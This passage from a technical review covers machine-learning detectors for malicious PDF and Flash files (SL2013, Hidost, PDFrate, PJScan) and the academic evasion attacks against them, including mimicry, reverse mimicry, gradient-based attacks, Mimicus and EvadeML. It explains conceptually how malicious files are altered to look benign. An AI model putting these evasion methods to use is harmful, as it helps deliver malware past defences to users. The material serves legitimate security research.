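| Only files with scripts that PJScan could extract | 99.91% | 99.97% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Malware two months newer than the training data | 93.6% | 95.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Ten weeks with weekly retraining | not tested | 87.14% | not tested | 0.0655% |

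In the Google test, both learners caught more of the malicious files than any of the 43 antivirus engines on VirusTotal, and 30 engines missed at least 15%. That comparison favours SL2013, which had trained on files from the same 18 days.

In the test on files with scripts, PJScan caught 71.9%. SL2013 did far better, but its false positive rate was over 100 times higher than in the Google test. Šrndić and Laskov blame the shortage of benign examples. Another probable reason is that every file in this test had a script, so having one no longer distinguished malicious files from benign ones. The two results are compatible, because the 10 false alarms among 90,834 benign files in the Google test could all have come from the few that had scripts.

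On malware that was two months newer, the SVM missed 539 of 11,409 files, and its miss rate rose from 0.12% to 4.7%. Šrndić concludes that attackers had little reason to change the structure of their files. They were trying to get past antivirus signatures, which they could do by changing the code, and they could ignore a research program that nobody had deployed. The 95.3% detection rate therefore reflects how malware changed when nobody was trying to evade SL2013, and is not a measure of resistance to attackers.

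The most realistic test ran from August to October 2012. Each week the researchers reselected the features, trained an SVM on the previous four weeks of VirusTotal files, and classified that week's files. SL2013 beat the best antivirus engine in seven of the ten weeks and tied with it in one, but overall it detected 87.14% of the malicious files, against the engine's 92.81%. Its false positive rate was about six times that in the Google test and twice that in the VirusTotal test, although the paper describes it as at the laboratory level.

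Two bad weeks caused the deficit. In week 14 of the collection, Poppler could not open over 900 of the malicious files. The researchers did not investigate, but suggested that the files were either too damaged to harm anyone or had triggered bugs in the parser. If Adobe Reader could open some of them, SL2013 had no features for those attacks.

### Week 12

In the first week of October 2012, the number of malicious PDF files submitted to VirusTotal jumped from about 2,000 a week to about 5,000. Most of the increase came from the 1,842 files with identical structural paths that SL2013 missed, and from a second such group of 2,595. The smaller group had 99 paths, and the larger had the same 99 plus 11 more. Šrndić and Laskov concluded that one source had automatically generated most of these files.

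SL2013 mapped the 4,437 files to only two points. The larger group's point lay well inside the malicious region, and the smaller group's lay just on the benign side of the boundary. SL2013 therefore missed 1,842 files, about 37% of the week's malware, because of one wrong decision. With a slightly different boundary, it might have caught both groups and nearly all of that week's malware. If it had missed both, it would have caught only about a tenth. Because the thousands of files behind a rate such as 87.14% are not independent, a few decisions about large families can move the rate by several points.

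The two points were close together, with a similarity of 0.97 if all 11 extra paths were among the selected features. They were separated because 8 of the 11 paths were strong signs of malice in the model. A linear SVM trained on the same data made the same mistake, so the curved boundary did not cause the error.

Šrndić later reran the ten-week experiment and measured the *area under the ROC curve*, which is the probability that a detector gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random benign one. The area stayed above 0.99 in every week, including this one. The 1,842 files must therefore have scored higher than nearly all benign files, and a lower threshold would have caught them.

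### The evasion tests and their correction

Šrndić and Laskov also examined deliberate evasion. They assumed the attacker knew the features and the trained model, either by training a copy on similar files or by taking the model from a product installed on users' computers. They also assumed the attacker would only add content, because removing parts of a malicious file might break the exploit.

A decision tree was easy to evade. Suppose a tree checks whether a file has `/OpenAction/JS` and, if it does, whether it also has `/Metadata`, and classifies the file as benign if it has both. An attacker who can read the tree can add `/Metadata` to a malicious file that has `/OpenAction/JS`, and the tree will call it benign. The researchers confirmed this with a real malicious file, which their tree misclassified after a single addition. They advised against using decision trees for security at all,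 and noted that random forests would be harder to evade but had the same underlying problem.

A linear SVM has a fixed weight for each path. With the count encoding, each further occurrence of a path changes the score by that path's weight, so a file with a score of 1.0 needs more than five extra occurrences of a path with weight −0.2 to score below zero. With the binary encoding, a path counts only once, so the attacker has to add several different paths. The researchers evaded the linear SVM this way too.

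The RBF SVM has no such list of weights. The effect of adding a path depends on what else the file contains, so an attacker who wants to find a small sufficient change faces a difficult optimisation problem. The approach that had worked on the linear SVM failed. The researchers then tried mimicry. They trained on 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign files, took the benign file that the SVM classified most confidently, and copied all its features into the vectors of 5,000 other malicious files. The RBF SVM had missed 28 of these files before and missed 30 afterwards. (The paper gives the increase as 0.025%, but two files in 5,000 are 0.04%.)

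The same attack reduced the linear SVM's accuracy to about 50%. Half of the test files were benign and the attack did not alter them, so nearly every malicious file evaded detection. The paper understates this result by describing it as a 50% success rate.

Šrndić and Laskov thought the RBF SVM resisted evasion because its decision boundary is curved. They reasoned that the attacker controls the paths, but the classifier uses a complicated transformation of them that is hard to invert. They also suggested a general rule that interpretable learning methods are easy to evade and opaque ones are hard to evade.

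The result they were explaining came from a programming error. In his dissertation, Šrndić reports that when he tried to reproduce the experiment, he found that the code had copied the features of the most benign-looking file in the *malicious* set. The altered files resembled other malware, so the SVM kept detecting them. After he corrected the code, the accuracy of the RBF SVM also fell to 50%. He withdrew the 2013 result and took the new one as evidence against SL2013's robustness. He added that other researchers would probably have found the mistake soon if he and Laskov had released the code.

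The kernel's formula suggests that the 2013 explanation could not hold. Suppose a malicious file has 99 paths and a benign file has 500, with 40 in common. They differ in 59 + 460 = 519 paths, so their similarity is 0.27. If the attacker copies the benign file's paths into the malicious one, the two files differ in only 59 paths, and their similarity rises to 0.86. The altered file differs from its original version in 460 paths, a similarity of 0.32. These numbers are invented, but any malicious file with few paths moves closer to a benign file with many when it copies that file's paths. The RBF SVM classifies a file by comparing it with training examples, so copying a benign document is a natural way to evade it.

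Finding the smallest change that fools a curved boundary may still be difficult, but an attacker can copy a benign file without that search and without knowing the model. The proposed trade-off between interpretability and robustness also loses its support, because the opaque method and the readable one failed the same test.

The corrected experiment changed vectors, not files, so it does not prove that a real file could produce every altered vector. For example, a Catalog has only one `/OpenAction` entry, which a script and a jump to a page may both need. But most paths in a benign document describe pages, fonts and metadata, which an attacker can add without disturbing the script.

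### Whether an attacker can only add

Šrndić and Laskov called their assumption that attackers would only add content intuitive, but admitted that they could not verify it. The corrected mimicry test makes the assumption less important, because adding content was enough to evade the detector. But the assumption also makes the detector look safer than it was, since attackers can make features disappear.

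If both groups of week 12 carried the same exploit, which the paper does not establish, then the exploit worked without the 11 extra paths, including the 8 that the model relied on most. SL2013 missed the files without these paths, which came from another run or setting of the same generator and not from an attempt to evade detection.

Adding a reference can also remove paths, because SL2013 keeps only the shortest path to each object. In an ordinary document, adding an opening action that jumps to page one moves all of that page's paths from `/Pages/Kids` to `/OpenAction`. The vector loses some features and gains others, even though the page is unchanged.

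SL2013's choice of features also leaves some objects out of the vector. Šrndić and Laskov (2016), in *Hidost*, the paper on SL2013's successor, point out that an object reached through an invented name, such as that of a font, has a path that no other file contains. Such a path is not among the selected features, so nothing below it affects the vector. Šrndić calls this the primary security weakness of SL2013 and notes that it is easy to exploit.

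### Merging equivalent paths

Hidost reduces this gap by merging paths that mean the same thing before it selects features, a technique called *structural path consolidation*. The authors read the paths in their collection, looked for groups that led to the same kind of object, and wrote 19 replacement rules for PDF.

Some of Hidost's rules remove repetition from paths. Long documents often arrange their pages in a tree with several levels, so the resources of one page may be at `/Pages/Kids/Resources` and those of another at `/Pages/Kids/Kids/Resources`. Hidost turns both into `/Pages/Resources`. It flattens linked lists, such as the bookmarks in an outline, in the same way. Other rules replace names that a file's author can choose, so `/Pages/Kids/Resources/Font/F1` and `/Pages/Kids/Resources/Font/F42` both become `/Pages/Resources/Font/Name`.

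The rules reduced the number of features in the weekly tests from an average of 10,412 to 1,237, or by 88%. The 6,087 features from 2013 were used in the laboratory tests, and features for the weekly tests were selected separately. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) reports 961 features in the latest version of Hidost.

Using the same learner, Šrndić got virtually identical detection results on PDF files with merged and unmerged paths. Merging made the model smaller and removed places where an attacker could hide something, since a font with a random name now counts as a font like any other.

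Merging closes only part of this route to evasion, as the dissertation acknowledges a few paragraphs after claiming that the route is closed. The rules cover only the places the authors had noticed. For instance, Hidost has no list of valid paths, so it cannot deal with an arbitrary new name in the Catalog itself. Closing that gap would require a complete, up-to-date model of the PDF standard's structure, which Šrndić considered out of scope. Merging also does nothing against mimicry, because a benign document's merged paths are as easy to copy as its original ones.

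### Numbers at the ends of the paths

SL2013 ignored what its paths led to. Hidost keeps the numbers and treats the values true and false as numbers too. It replaces every string, name or other object with 1. If a path leads to several values, Hidost takes their median, and a path that the file lacks gets 0. Applying the published rules to the greeting file gives nine features:

| Path in SL2013 | Path in Hidost | Value in Hidost |
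|---|---|---|
| `/OpenAction/JS` | Unchanged | 1 |
| `/OpenAction/S` | Unchanged | 1 |
| `/Pages/Count` | Unchanged | 1 |
| `/Pages/Kids/Contents/Length` | `/Pages/Contents/Length` | 16 |
| `/Pages/Kids/MediaBox` | `/Pages/MediaBox` | 306 |
| `/Pages/Kids/Parent` | `/Pages/` | 1 |
| `/Pages/Kids/Resources` | `/Pages/Resources` | 1 |
| `/Pages/Kids/Type` and `/Pages/Type` | `/Pages/Type` | 1 |
| `/Type` | Unchanged | 1 |

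The 306 is the median of 0, 0, 612 and 792, halfway between the two middle values. An A4 page, usually 595 by 842 units, gives 297.5. Hidost can therefore learn to tell US Letter pages from A4. Page size has nothing to do with exploits, but it may well distinguish two collections that came from different sources.

The median also hides outliers. If 99 streams have ordinary lengths and one is enormous, the median hardly changes. Šrndić chose it because it describes typical values well when there are outliers, and he notes that this is not a defence against an attacker. A value of 0 also looks the same as a missing path, so the vector cannot distinguish a path whose value is "false" from one that is absent.

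The numbers made no significant difference to Hidost's results on PDF files, but they mattered for *SWF*, the format of Adobe Flash, which displayed animations and video in web browsers and was also a frequent target of attackers. A SWF file is a sequence of tags, each with named fields. Hidost treats the tags as children of an artificial root, which gives paths such as `/SetBackgroundColor/BackgroundColor/Red`. SWF does not let file authors invent names, so two merging rules were enough, and the training files contained only 3,177 paths.

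Including the numbers cut the false positive rate on SWF files by as much as half compared with binary features. Šrndić suggests that malicious PDF files use parts of the format that benign files seldom use, whereas malicious SWF files mostly put unusual values in commonly used parts. A list of paths can reveal the rarely used parts but not the unusual values.

The SWF results were weaker than the PDF results, mainly because there were only 2,490 malicious files against 38,326 benign ones, and most of the malicious files were old. When Šrndić kept all earlier malware in the training data instead of discarding it after four periods of about two weeks, the true positive rate rose by 5 to 10 points in the early periods and about 20 points in the later ones. Hidost then ranked among the best engines on VirusTotal for SWF. *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017) objects that the features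 come from the training files, so a malicious file with completely different paths might escape detection. Invented names caused the same weakness in PDF. SWF authors cannot invent names, but they can still use rarely seen combinations of tags.

### The learner and the changing features

Hidost repeated SL2013's ten-week test on the same PDF files and detected more of the malicious ones than any engine on VirusTotal, even though the researchers collected the engines' verdicts after the experiment, when the products had had time to add signatures. Hidost's improvement over SL2013 came from replacing the SVM with a random forest of 200 trees, rather than from the merged paths or numeric values. When Šrndić gave SL2013's original features to the same forest, SL2013's poor October result largely disappeared as well.

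The two researchers had warned in 2013 that random forests share the basic weakness of decision trees. Šrndić did not test Hidost against evasion in the dissertation and left open how well the forest and the merged paths would hold up against a well-designed attack.

Merging did clearly affect how fast the features became outdated. The weekly tests selected features again before each training, keeping paths that occurred in at least 1,000 files from the previous four weeks. As software and malware change, some paths rise above this threshold and others drop below it. *Hidost* defines this *feature set drift* as the share of features added, removed or kept from one week to the next.

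Without merging, up to 9% of the features were new in some weeks of the first half of the experiment. In the second half, many features became obsolete, and in one week almost a fifth of the previous week's features disappeared. With merging, consecutive weeks always shared well over 90% of their features, and the drift was about half as large.

Šrndić presents this as protection against changes in malware. It probably reflects ordinary documents more than malware, because about 93% of the files were benign and the selection rule ignored the class. If a popular program starts naming its fonts differently, thousands of benign files acquire new paths within a month. A large batch of malware can have the same effect. The 2,595 files in the larger October group shared one set of paths, so they alone were enough to lift each path over the limit of 1,000.

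## Tests in 2013 and 2014 of which features an attacker can set

The makers of PDFrate and SL2013 had tested evasion on their own detectors, mostly by changing feature vectors instead of files. Smutz and Stavrou, who made PDFrate, claim in their technical report that a wide range of carefully extracted features makes a classifier robust. Other researchers tested that claim in 2013 and 2014 and found that an attacker who controlled a third of PDFrate's features could evade the detector.

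### An attack inside an ordinary document

The mimicry that Smutz and Stavrou simulated starts from a malicious file and gives it benign features. Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto (2013), in *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb*, worked in the opposite direction. In *reverse mimicry*, the attacker takes a benign document and puts malicious content into it, changing the rest as little as possible. Smutz and Stavrou (2015), in *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis*, describe the three versions that the Cagliari researchers made:

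| Version | What they put into the benign document | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded program | Malware that starts when the document opens | CVE-2010-1240 |
| Embedded PDF | A malicious PDF that opens along with the document | CVE-2009-4324 |
| Injected script | The JavaScript from that malicious PDF | CVE-2009-4324 |

Maiorca and colleagues tried such files on several published detectors, including PDFrate, and reported that the technique easily defeats detection by logical structure. Šrndić and Laskov also describe it as effective against PDFrate, but say the experiment was small.

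The result follows from the encodings, which describe a document by its totals and the list of things it contains. A small malicious part hardly changes either. If a benign file has 500 of SL2013's selected paths and an attacker's script adds three, the two vectors differ in three places, so the RBF kernel gives the files a similarity of exp(−0.0025 · 3) ≈ 0.99. An SVM that classified the original as benign by a wide margin will almost certainly classify the altered copy as benign too.

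If a classifier gave `/OpenAction/JS` enough weight to outweigh the other 500 paths combined, it would flag every benign document that runs a script on opening. PJScan similarly flagged one in six of its benign files with scripts. A detector that weighs the whole file avoids these false alarms because ordinary content makes the file look more benign, but reverse mimicry exploits this by hiding malicious content in an otherwise ordinary file.

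The embedded PDF is even harder to notice. Its contents are inside a compressed stream, so PDFrate's byte search finds none of its markers. SL2013 would record that there is an attachment, through a path such as `/Names/EmbeddedFiles`, but not what the attachment contains. PJScan ignores pages and fonts, so a benign document around the script would not affect its verdict, but it doesn't look for scripts inside an embedded file.

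By 2012, attackers had already done something similar in the email attachment built around a news story, but PDFrate still detected it. Maiorca and colleagues took more care to preserve the original structure.

An attacker can also use reverse mimicry without the classifier, the training data or even a list of features. The attack starts from a benign document, so most of the incidental features a detector has learned will already have benign values.

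### Keyword counts that can only grow

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented at a conference in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues measured how much an attacker has to add to a malicious file before a classifier accepts it. The group, which included the makers of both Malware Slayer and SL2013, used Malware Slayer's keyword counts.

Like SL2013's makers, they assumed that an attacker could add content but not remove any. PDF's mechanism for saving changes makes it easy to insert new objects. This is one reason PDF became the most studied document format in research of this kind, according to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*.

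The attacker's task is then an optimisation problem. Let x₀ be the keyword counts of the original malicious file, x the counts after the attack, and g(x) the classifier's score, where a negative score means benign. The attacker wants to

minimise g(x), subject to x ≥ x₀ and Σ (x − x₀) ≤ d.

Under the first condition, no count may fall. The second limits the total number of added keywords to d, which the researchers varied from 0 to 50. To solve the problem, they used *gradient descent*, which repeatedly finds and makes the small change that would lower the score fastest.

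Their data consisted of 500 malicious files from Contagio and 500 benign files from the web. In each of five runs they trained on half the files and tested on the other half, with about 100 keywords as features. They capped every count at 100 so that a few extreme files would not dominate. For each limit d they recorded how many malicious files the classifier missed when its threshold allowed a false positive rate of 0.5%.

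A linear SVM missed nearly every malicious file after 5 to 10 keywords were added. The gradient of a linear score is its list of weights, which is the same everywhere, so the best keyword to add first is also the best to add next. In most cases it was `/Linearized`, which marks a file arranged for fast viewing over the web. Because the cap was 100 and no attack added more than 50 keywords, repeating this one keyword would usually have been enough. A real document has no use for ten such markers, but in a linear classifier the tenth changes the score as much as the first. SL2013's binary encoding would have counted only one of them.

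The RBF SVM held out longer, and a small neural network seemed much more robust still. Biggio and colleagues traced the network's apparent strength to the shape of its score. Far from the boundary the score is almost flat, so gradient descent finds no direction that improves it and stops. They therefore added a second term to the quantity being minimised:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h).

Here the xᵢ are n benign files, k is a similarity measure like the RBF kernel, h sets how fast similarity falls with distance, and λ sets the term's weight. The sum is large when x is near many benign files, so the search moves towards them even where g is flat. With this term, the attack succeeded far more often against the neural network, and also against the RBF SVM in one of its settings. It worked less well against the linear SVM, where the search without the term already took the shortest route.

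So the network had seemed robust partly because the search had failed to find files that evaded it. Moving a file towards known benign ones got it across the network's decision boundary, as it did with the RBF SVM in the corrected test of SL2013.

The attack also worked without access to the classifier. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute on 100 files, a fifth as many as the target had, and labelled them with the target's verdicts. Using the true labels gave similar results, so the attacker did not need the verdicts. In the runs without the second term, attacks developed on the substitute succeeded only slightly less often than attacks developed on the target itself.

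Each test set in the experiment contained about 250 benign files, so a false positive rate of 0.5% corresponds to roughly one file, which makes the threshold imprecise. The researchers didn't attack the random forest that Malware Slayer used, because their method needs a score with a gradient and a forest has none. They worked with feature vectors rather than PDF files, although they argue that anyone could turn the vectors back into files by inserting the missing keywords.

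The keywords the attacks changed most often included `/Linearized`, `/OpenAction`, `/Comment`, `/Root` and `/PageLayout`, all of which the researchers found mainly in legitimate files. `/OpenAction` is surprising because SL2013's linear SVM treated it as a sign of malware. The encodings probably explain the difference. A keyword count doesn't distinguish an opening action that jumps to a page from one that runs a script, whereas SL2013 has separate paths for them, `/OpenAction/D` and `/OpenAction/JS`. When a detector merges the two, an attacker can add an action that jumps to a page to offset one that runs a script.

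Biggio and colleagues doubted that logical structure alone was enough to detect malicious PDF files. They suggested drawing the boundary tightly around the benign class, so that a file carrying an exploit would have to closely resemble benign files to evade detection, but they expected this to cause more false alarms. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) later used the same keyword counts on 5,993 malicious and 5,591 legitimate files. It measured a classifier's security as the minimum number of keywords an attacker must add to a malicious file to evade detection, averaged over the malicious files. With this measure, a designer can compare feature sets by how hard they make evasion as well as by accuracy.

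### Sorting PDFrate's features by who can set them

PDFrate was a more realistic target because it was in use. Its website accepted any PDF file and returned the share of trees that classified it as malicious. The site offered three models trained on different collections. Šrndić and Laskov attacked the one trained on Contagio because its training files were public.

The technical report on PDFrate describes 135 of its 202 features, and the other 67 were undisclosed. Šrndić and Laskov used these descriptions to write their own feature extraction program, and they compared its results with the information that the PDFrate website displayed for test files. Their software, Mimicus, could then change some of the features in a real malicious file. Because PDFrate counted bytes that PDF readers ignore, Mimicus could do this without affecting what the document showed or did.

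Mimicus could raise or lower the values of 35 features, about a sixth of the total. It could increase another 33 but not reduce them. The table uses the earlier grouping of the 135 known features. Its third column comes from subtracting the published lists from those groups.

| Feature group | Free to set | Increase only | Fixed (not set directly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text fields, such as title and author | 30 | 0 | 6 |
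| Dates | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Whole file | 1 (PDF version) | 1 (size) | 0 |
| Marker counts | 0 | 22 | 1 |
| Page boxes | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Images | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Document identifiers | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Mismatches | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Ratios | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Lengths | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Positions | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Undisclosed | 0 | 0 | 67 |
| Total | 35 | 33 | 134 |

All the free features except the PDF version describe metadata. They are the counts of letters, digits, dots and other characters in six text fields, and the times and time zones of creation and last change. No exploit needs a particular title or time zone. The features that can only increase are mostly counts. Mimicus left a file's existing contents alone to avoid damaging the exploit, so it could add font markers but could not remove script markers.

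"Fixed" describes the limits of Mimicus, and a more patient attacker could change more features. Šrndić and Laskov left the fixed features alone because changing them would have required delicate edits to the file and might have broken the exploit. Someone who writes a malicious file from scratch, for example, can choose its identifiers. Mimicus could only raise the script marker counts in the middle column, but an attacker can lower them by hiding the markers in an object stream.

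Mimicus could directly change five of the ten features that ranked highest in the copy of PDFrate: the counts of fonts, `obj`, `endobj` and the two script markers. The other five were three positions, the length of the shortest stream and the length of the producer field.

### Features that depend on one another

An attacker who changes one of PDFrate's features usually changes others too. Adding 30 bytes of author information to the greeting file changes the counts of characters in the author field, but it also increases the file size from 611 to 641 bytes. `/MediaBox` is still 218 bytes from the start, so the relative position of the last box marker falls from 0.357 to 0.340. Every other relative position and any ratio that involves file size also change.

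Šrndić and Laskov print the values for one malicious file at three stages: before the attack, as the gradient method wanted them, and as they turned out in the altered file. Some of them are:

| Feature | Before | Wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `count_font` | 0 | 86 | 86 |
| `count_page` | 0 | 29 | 29 |
| `count_obj` | 14 | 922 | 922 |
| `count_endobj` | 11 | 918 | 465 |
| `count_javascript` | 3 | 0 | 3 |
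| `author_len` | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| `image_totalpx` | 0 | 0 | 813,898 |
| `pos_acroform_min` | 0.07043 | 0.07043 | 0.00716 |
| `size` | 2,726 | −426,760 | 26,782 |

The author field had 11 characters because the method had set separate targets of 2 lower-case letters, 1 upper-case letter, 3 digits and 5 other characters. (The paper calls `author_len` directly modifiable here but omits it from its list of modifiable features.) The form marker `/AcroForm` stayed about 192 bytes from the start of the file, but the file had grown almost tenfold, so the marker's relative position fell from 7% to 0.7%. Mimicus ignored the negative file size, which is impossible, like the negative counts in the 2012 simulation.

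The method's target was also zero script markers, but the file kept its three. Even so, a 2.7 kB file with no fonts or pages in its raw bytes now had PDFrate features like those of an illustrated 29-page document.

### How far the scores fell

To test their attack, Šrndić and Laskov drew 100 malicious files at random from Contagio. PDFrate had been trained on these files, which should have made evasion harder. Before the attack, all but three received 100% of the votes.

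The researchers used two methods, mimicry and the gradient method of Biggio and colleagues. In mimicry, the simpler method, Mimicus copied the modifiable features of a benign file into the malicious one. It did this with 30 different benign files, scored the results with a local classifier, and kept the best. The gradient method cannot attack a random forest, so the researchers used it against an SVM of their own and uploaded the resulting files to PDFrate.

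They also varied what the attacker knew. An attacker without PDFrate's training files used a substitute collection of the same size, made up of VirusTotal malware and benign files from Google. These are the median scores that PDFrate gave the altered files:

| What the attacker knew | Mimicry | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the features | 42% | about 33% |
| Also the type of classifier | 37% | does not apply |
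| Some features and the training files | not stated | 29% |
| Some features, the type of classifier and the training files | 28% | does not apply |

In every case except the weakest mimicry attack, at least three quarters of the files scored below 50%, the usual threshold. Wepawet, the service that ran scripts in a sandbox, still classified all the files as malicious, so the changes had not disabled the attacks.

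Most of the drop in PDFrate's median score came from knowing some of the features. Also knowing the training files and the classifier type lowered the median by about 5 more points for the gradient method and the best attack. The substitute data were a poor imitation of the original. An SVM trained on them reached 99.5% accuracy on files from the same collection but only 61% on Contagio, little better than guessing. The gradient method still lowered PDFrate's median to about a third using this SVM, perhaps because fonts, pages and metadata are signs of a benign document in almost any collection.

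Lowering PDFrate's threshold enough to catch every file from the strongest mimicry attack would apparently have raised its false positive rate to about 7%. At that rate, the 99,703 benign files in the 2012 university capture would have produced about 7,000 false alarms.

The gradient method changed 45 features in almost every file, so the attacks did not rely on a few important ones. Smutz and Stavrou had simulated an attacker who changed the six strongest features, but an attacker who can change dozens doesn't need to know which are strongest.

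PDFrate's byte search made this attack easier, because Mimicus could add text that was not really part of the document. Šrndić and Laskov concede that anyone who knew what to look for could easily detect this text, and a detector that parses files as Adobe Reader does would have ignored it. This limits how far the result applies to SL2013 and Hidost. But with more work, an attacker could also add real pages, fonts and images, which a careful parser would count.

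### Retraining on the wrong attack

In 2012 Smutz and Stavrou protected their forest by altering some of its malicious training files in the way they expected an attacker to. Šrndić and Laskov rebuilt both the attack and the defence. When they changed the feature vectors, as the original study had, they got similar results. When they tried to produce real files with those values, the attack had almost no further effect after the first one or two features. They attributed this to unintended changes in other features and to Mimicus being able to change only half of its ten target features.

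The defence worked as before against the random replacement it had been trained on, but the retrained forest recognised fewer than 10% of Mimicus's own mimicry files. When the researchers trained it on mimicry files instead, it resisted mimicry again.

The forest had thus learned to recognize one kind of altered file, but not to ignore features that anyone can change. Šrndić and Laskov conclude that retraining works when the defender correctly anticipates the attack, which they consider unrealistic to expect in practice. They tested two attacks, and a forest trained on many different ones might do better.

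### Whether interdependence and secrecy protect a detector

In their 2015 reply, Smutz and Stavrou argued that PDFrate's features depend so much on one another that it is harder to construct a file with a chosen feature vector, although designers normally avoid such redundancy. An attacker who sets six features to particular values will change others in the process. The failure of the 2012 attack on real files supports their argument.

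But an attacker only needs a feature vector that enough trees classify as benign, not an exact one. Adding content makes a file larger, increases its counts and reduces the attack's share of it, and these changes mostly make the file resemble a longer, more ordinary document. Dependencies between features don't hinder reverse mimicry, because it starts from a benign file that already satisfies them.

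Šrndić and Laskov, who carried out the attacks, saw no way to protect detectors built on easily computed by-products of malware except by hiding enough information about the features. They had no method for an attacker who lacked this information. They also noted that PDFrate's website revealed more than necessary by returning the exact share of votes instead of a verdict.

The 2014 attack on PDFrate succeeded with a third of the features hidden, but those features contributed little to the classifier. Smutz and Stavrou, who could inspect all 202, found that none of the 67 undisclosed features ranked in the top 20 and only 14 ranked in the top 100. Most concerned rare structural items, and accuracy stopped improving beyond about 130 features. A copy of PDFrate without the 67 features gave nearly the same scores as the original. The experiment therefore shows that hiding weak features is useless,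 but leaves open whether hiding strong ones would help. Reverse mimicry is better evidence against secrecy because it needs no list of features.

Šrndić and Laskov also proposed features closer to the cause of the attack, such as n-grams of shellcode or, as in PJScan, of JavaScript tokens. They cite a proof that evading n-gram detectors exactly is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. But an attacker needs only one file that gets through, and adding unfamiliar 4-grams always lowers PJScan's score.

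Smutz and Stavrou suggested treating disagreement among the trees as a warning. They divided the range of scores into quarters. If nearly all the trees agree, the verdict is probably sound, but a score in the middle two quarters suggests that the forest cannot classify the document reliably, and the detector should answer "uncertain". The published median scores of 28% to 42% all fall in this range, so by this standard PDFrate was not fooled as badly as the 50% threshold implied. Smutz and Stavrou tested the method on more than 10,000 documents from VirusTotal and on files from nine evasion scenarios, three of them reverse mimicry, and reported that it exposed most of the scenarios.

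The method also marks some ordinary files as uncertain, and someone has to deal with them. The strongest mimicry attack had a median only three points above the 25% line, so many of its files may have been below it. The warning also depends on the trees giving different answers. If an attacker hides an exploit in a compressed part of a benign document, nearly every feature keeps its benign value, and the trees may well all give the same wrong answer.

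## Research from 2016 to 2019 on features an exploit cannot do without

Mimicus, the program from the 2014 study of PDFrate, changed only the features that Šrndić and Laskov had judged safe to change, and it did not alter a file's existing contents. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, dropped both restrictions. Their program, EvadeML, randomly inserts, deletes and replaces objects in a malicious PDF, using material from three benign documents. It opens each variant with Adobe Reader in a sandbox, discards variants that are no longer malicious, and continues from those that the classifier scores as most benign.

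EvadeML needs the classifier's scores but not a list of its features. Comparing its successful variants with the original files therefore shows which features can change without breaking the exploit, including some that nobody had thought of changing.

### Features that changed while the attack still worked

Xu and colleagues tested a reimplementation of PDFrate with its 135 documented features, and SL2013, which they call Hidost. According to their conference slides, the two classifiers were 99.76% and 99.96% accurate before the EvadeML attack. For each of 500 malicious files, EvadeML found working variants that the PDFrate copy classified as benign, and it did the same against SL2013.

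Both classifiers detected the 500 files, which came from 1,384 Contagio files that still attacked in the sandbox after the researchers' software had rewritten them. The PDFrate copy detected 1,378 of the 1,384, but SL2013 detected only 502. SL2013 therefore missed 64% of the files, whereas the slides give its miss rate as 0.56%, and the paper does not explain the difference. The rewriting may have changed the files' structure, or the files may have differed from the VirusTotal malware on which SL2013 had trained.

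The table shows some of the most frequent changes:

| Classifier | Change | Share of successful variants |
|---|---|---|
| PDFrate copy (16,985 variants) | File size rose | 100% |
| | Number of `stream` markers rose | 99.9% |
| | Last box marker moved towards the end | 99% |
| | Number of `/JavaScript` markers fell | 63% |
| SL2013 (2,859 variants) | `/Metadata` appeared | 88% |
| | `/PageLabels` appeared | 86% |
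| | `/Names/JavaScript/Names/S` disappeared | 47% |
| | `/Outlines` disappeared | 22% |

EvadeML changed 68 of the PDFrate copy's features, by coincidence the same number that Mimicus could set. But EvadeML's 68 include all 15 positions, all 6 lengths and the 3 size ratios, none of which Mimicus could set directly.

The fall in `/JavaScript` markers surprised Xu and colleagues, because these exploits depend on scripts. They explained that the feature counts a keyword, and that the targeted version of Adobe Reader ran the script without it.

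In one example, inserting ordinary pages lowered a file's PDFrate score from 0.998 to 0.43 and raised its font count from 0 to 70. When the researchers changed only the font count in the original file, the score fell by 0.114. When they reset only the font count in the altered file, the score rose by 0.392. The font count thus mattered much more once the other features looked benign, as expected from trees that test several features in turn. Raising the page count from 1 to 68 had no net effect.

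Xu and colleagues call a feature *non-robust* if an attacker can manipulate it without disrupting the malicious behaviour, which is nearly what this report calls attacker-controllable. They argue that the classifiers had learned artifacts of the training files, such as the lack of fonts. They recommend removing non-robust features but suspect that neither classifier would have any features left, so they call for "deeper features" based on what a file's contents mean, without specifying any.

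Variants made to evade SL2013 also evaded the PDFrate copy for 388 of the 500 files, while those made to evade PDFrate also evaded SL2013 for only two. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the features. Adding or deleting an object to change SL2013's paths also changes PDFrate's counts and positions, but many changes to those counts don't change the paths. For example, an encoding that records only whether a path exists is the same for seventy fonts as for one.

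### The assumption behind SL2013's claim of robustness

In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov described the SVM with the RBF kernel as "almost immune" to sophisticated attacks, assuming that an attacker could only add content. Xu and colleagues' experiment showed that an attacker could also remove content, since 2,098 of the 2,859 variants that evaded SL2013 had lost at least one path.

But its failure does not explain why SL2013 was so easy to evade, because the other 761 variants only added paths, the kind of attack SL2013 was supposed to withstand. The more damaging mistake was to infer that other attacks would fail from one mimicry test that failed because of a programming error. Xu and colleagues accept that the same caution applies to their own tool, since a classifier that withstands EvadeML could still be evaded by a more skilful attacker.

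The figure of 500 out of 500 was also slightly too high. In *Feature Conservation in Adversarial Classifier Evasion* (2017), Tong, Li and colleagues found and corrected a flaw in how EvadeML extracted features. They then retrained SL2013 on Contagio files and attacked it with 100 of the 500 malicious files. EvadeML succeeded with 84. Against the real Hidost, the 2016 successor with merged paths, EvadeML failed on only 2% of the files, so merging had not made evasion harder.

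### Finding the features that have to stay

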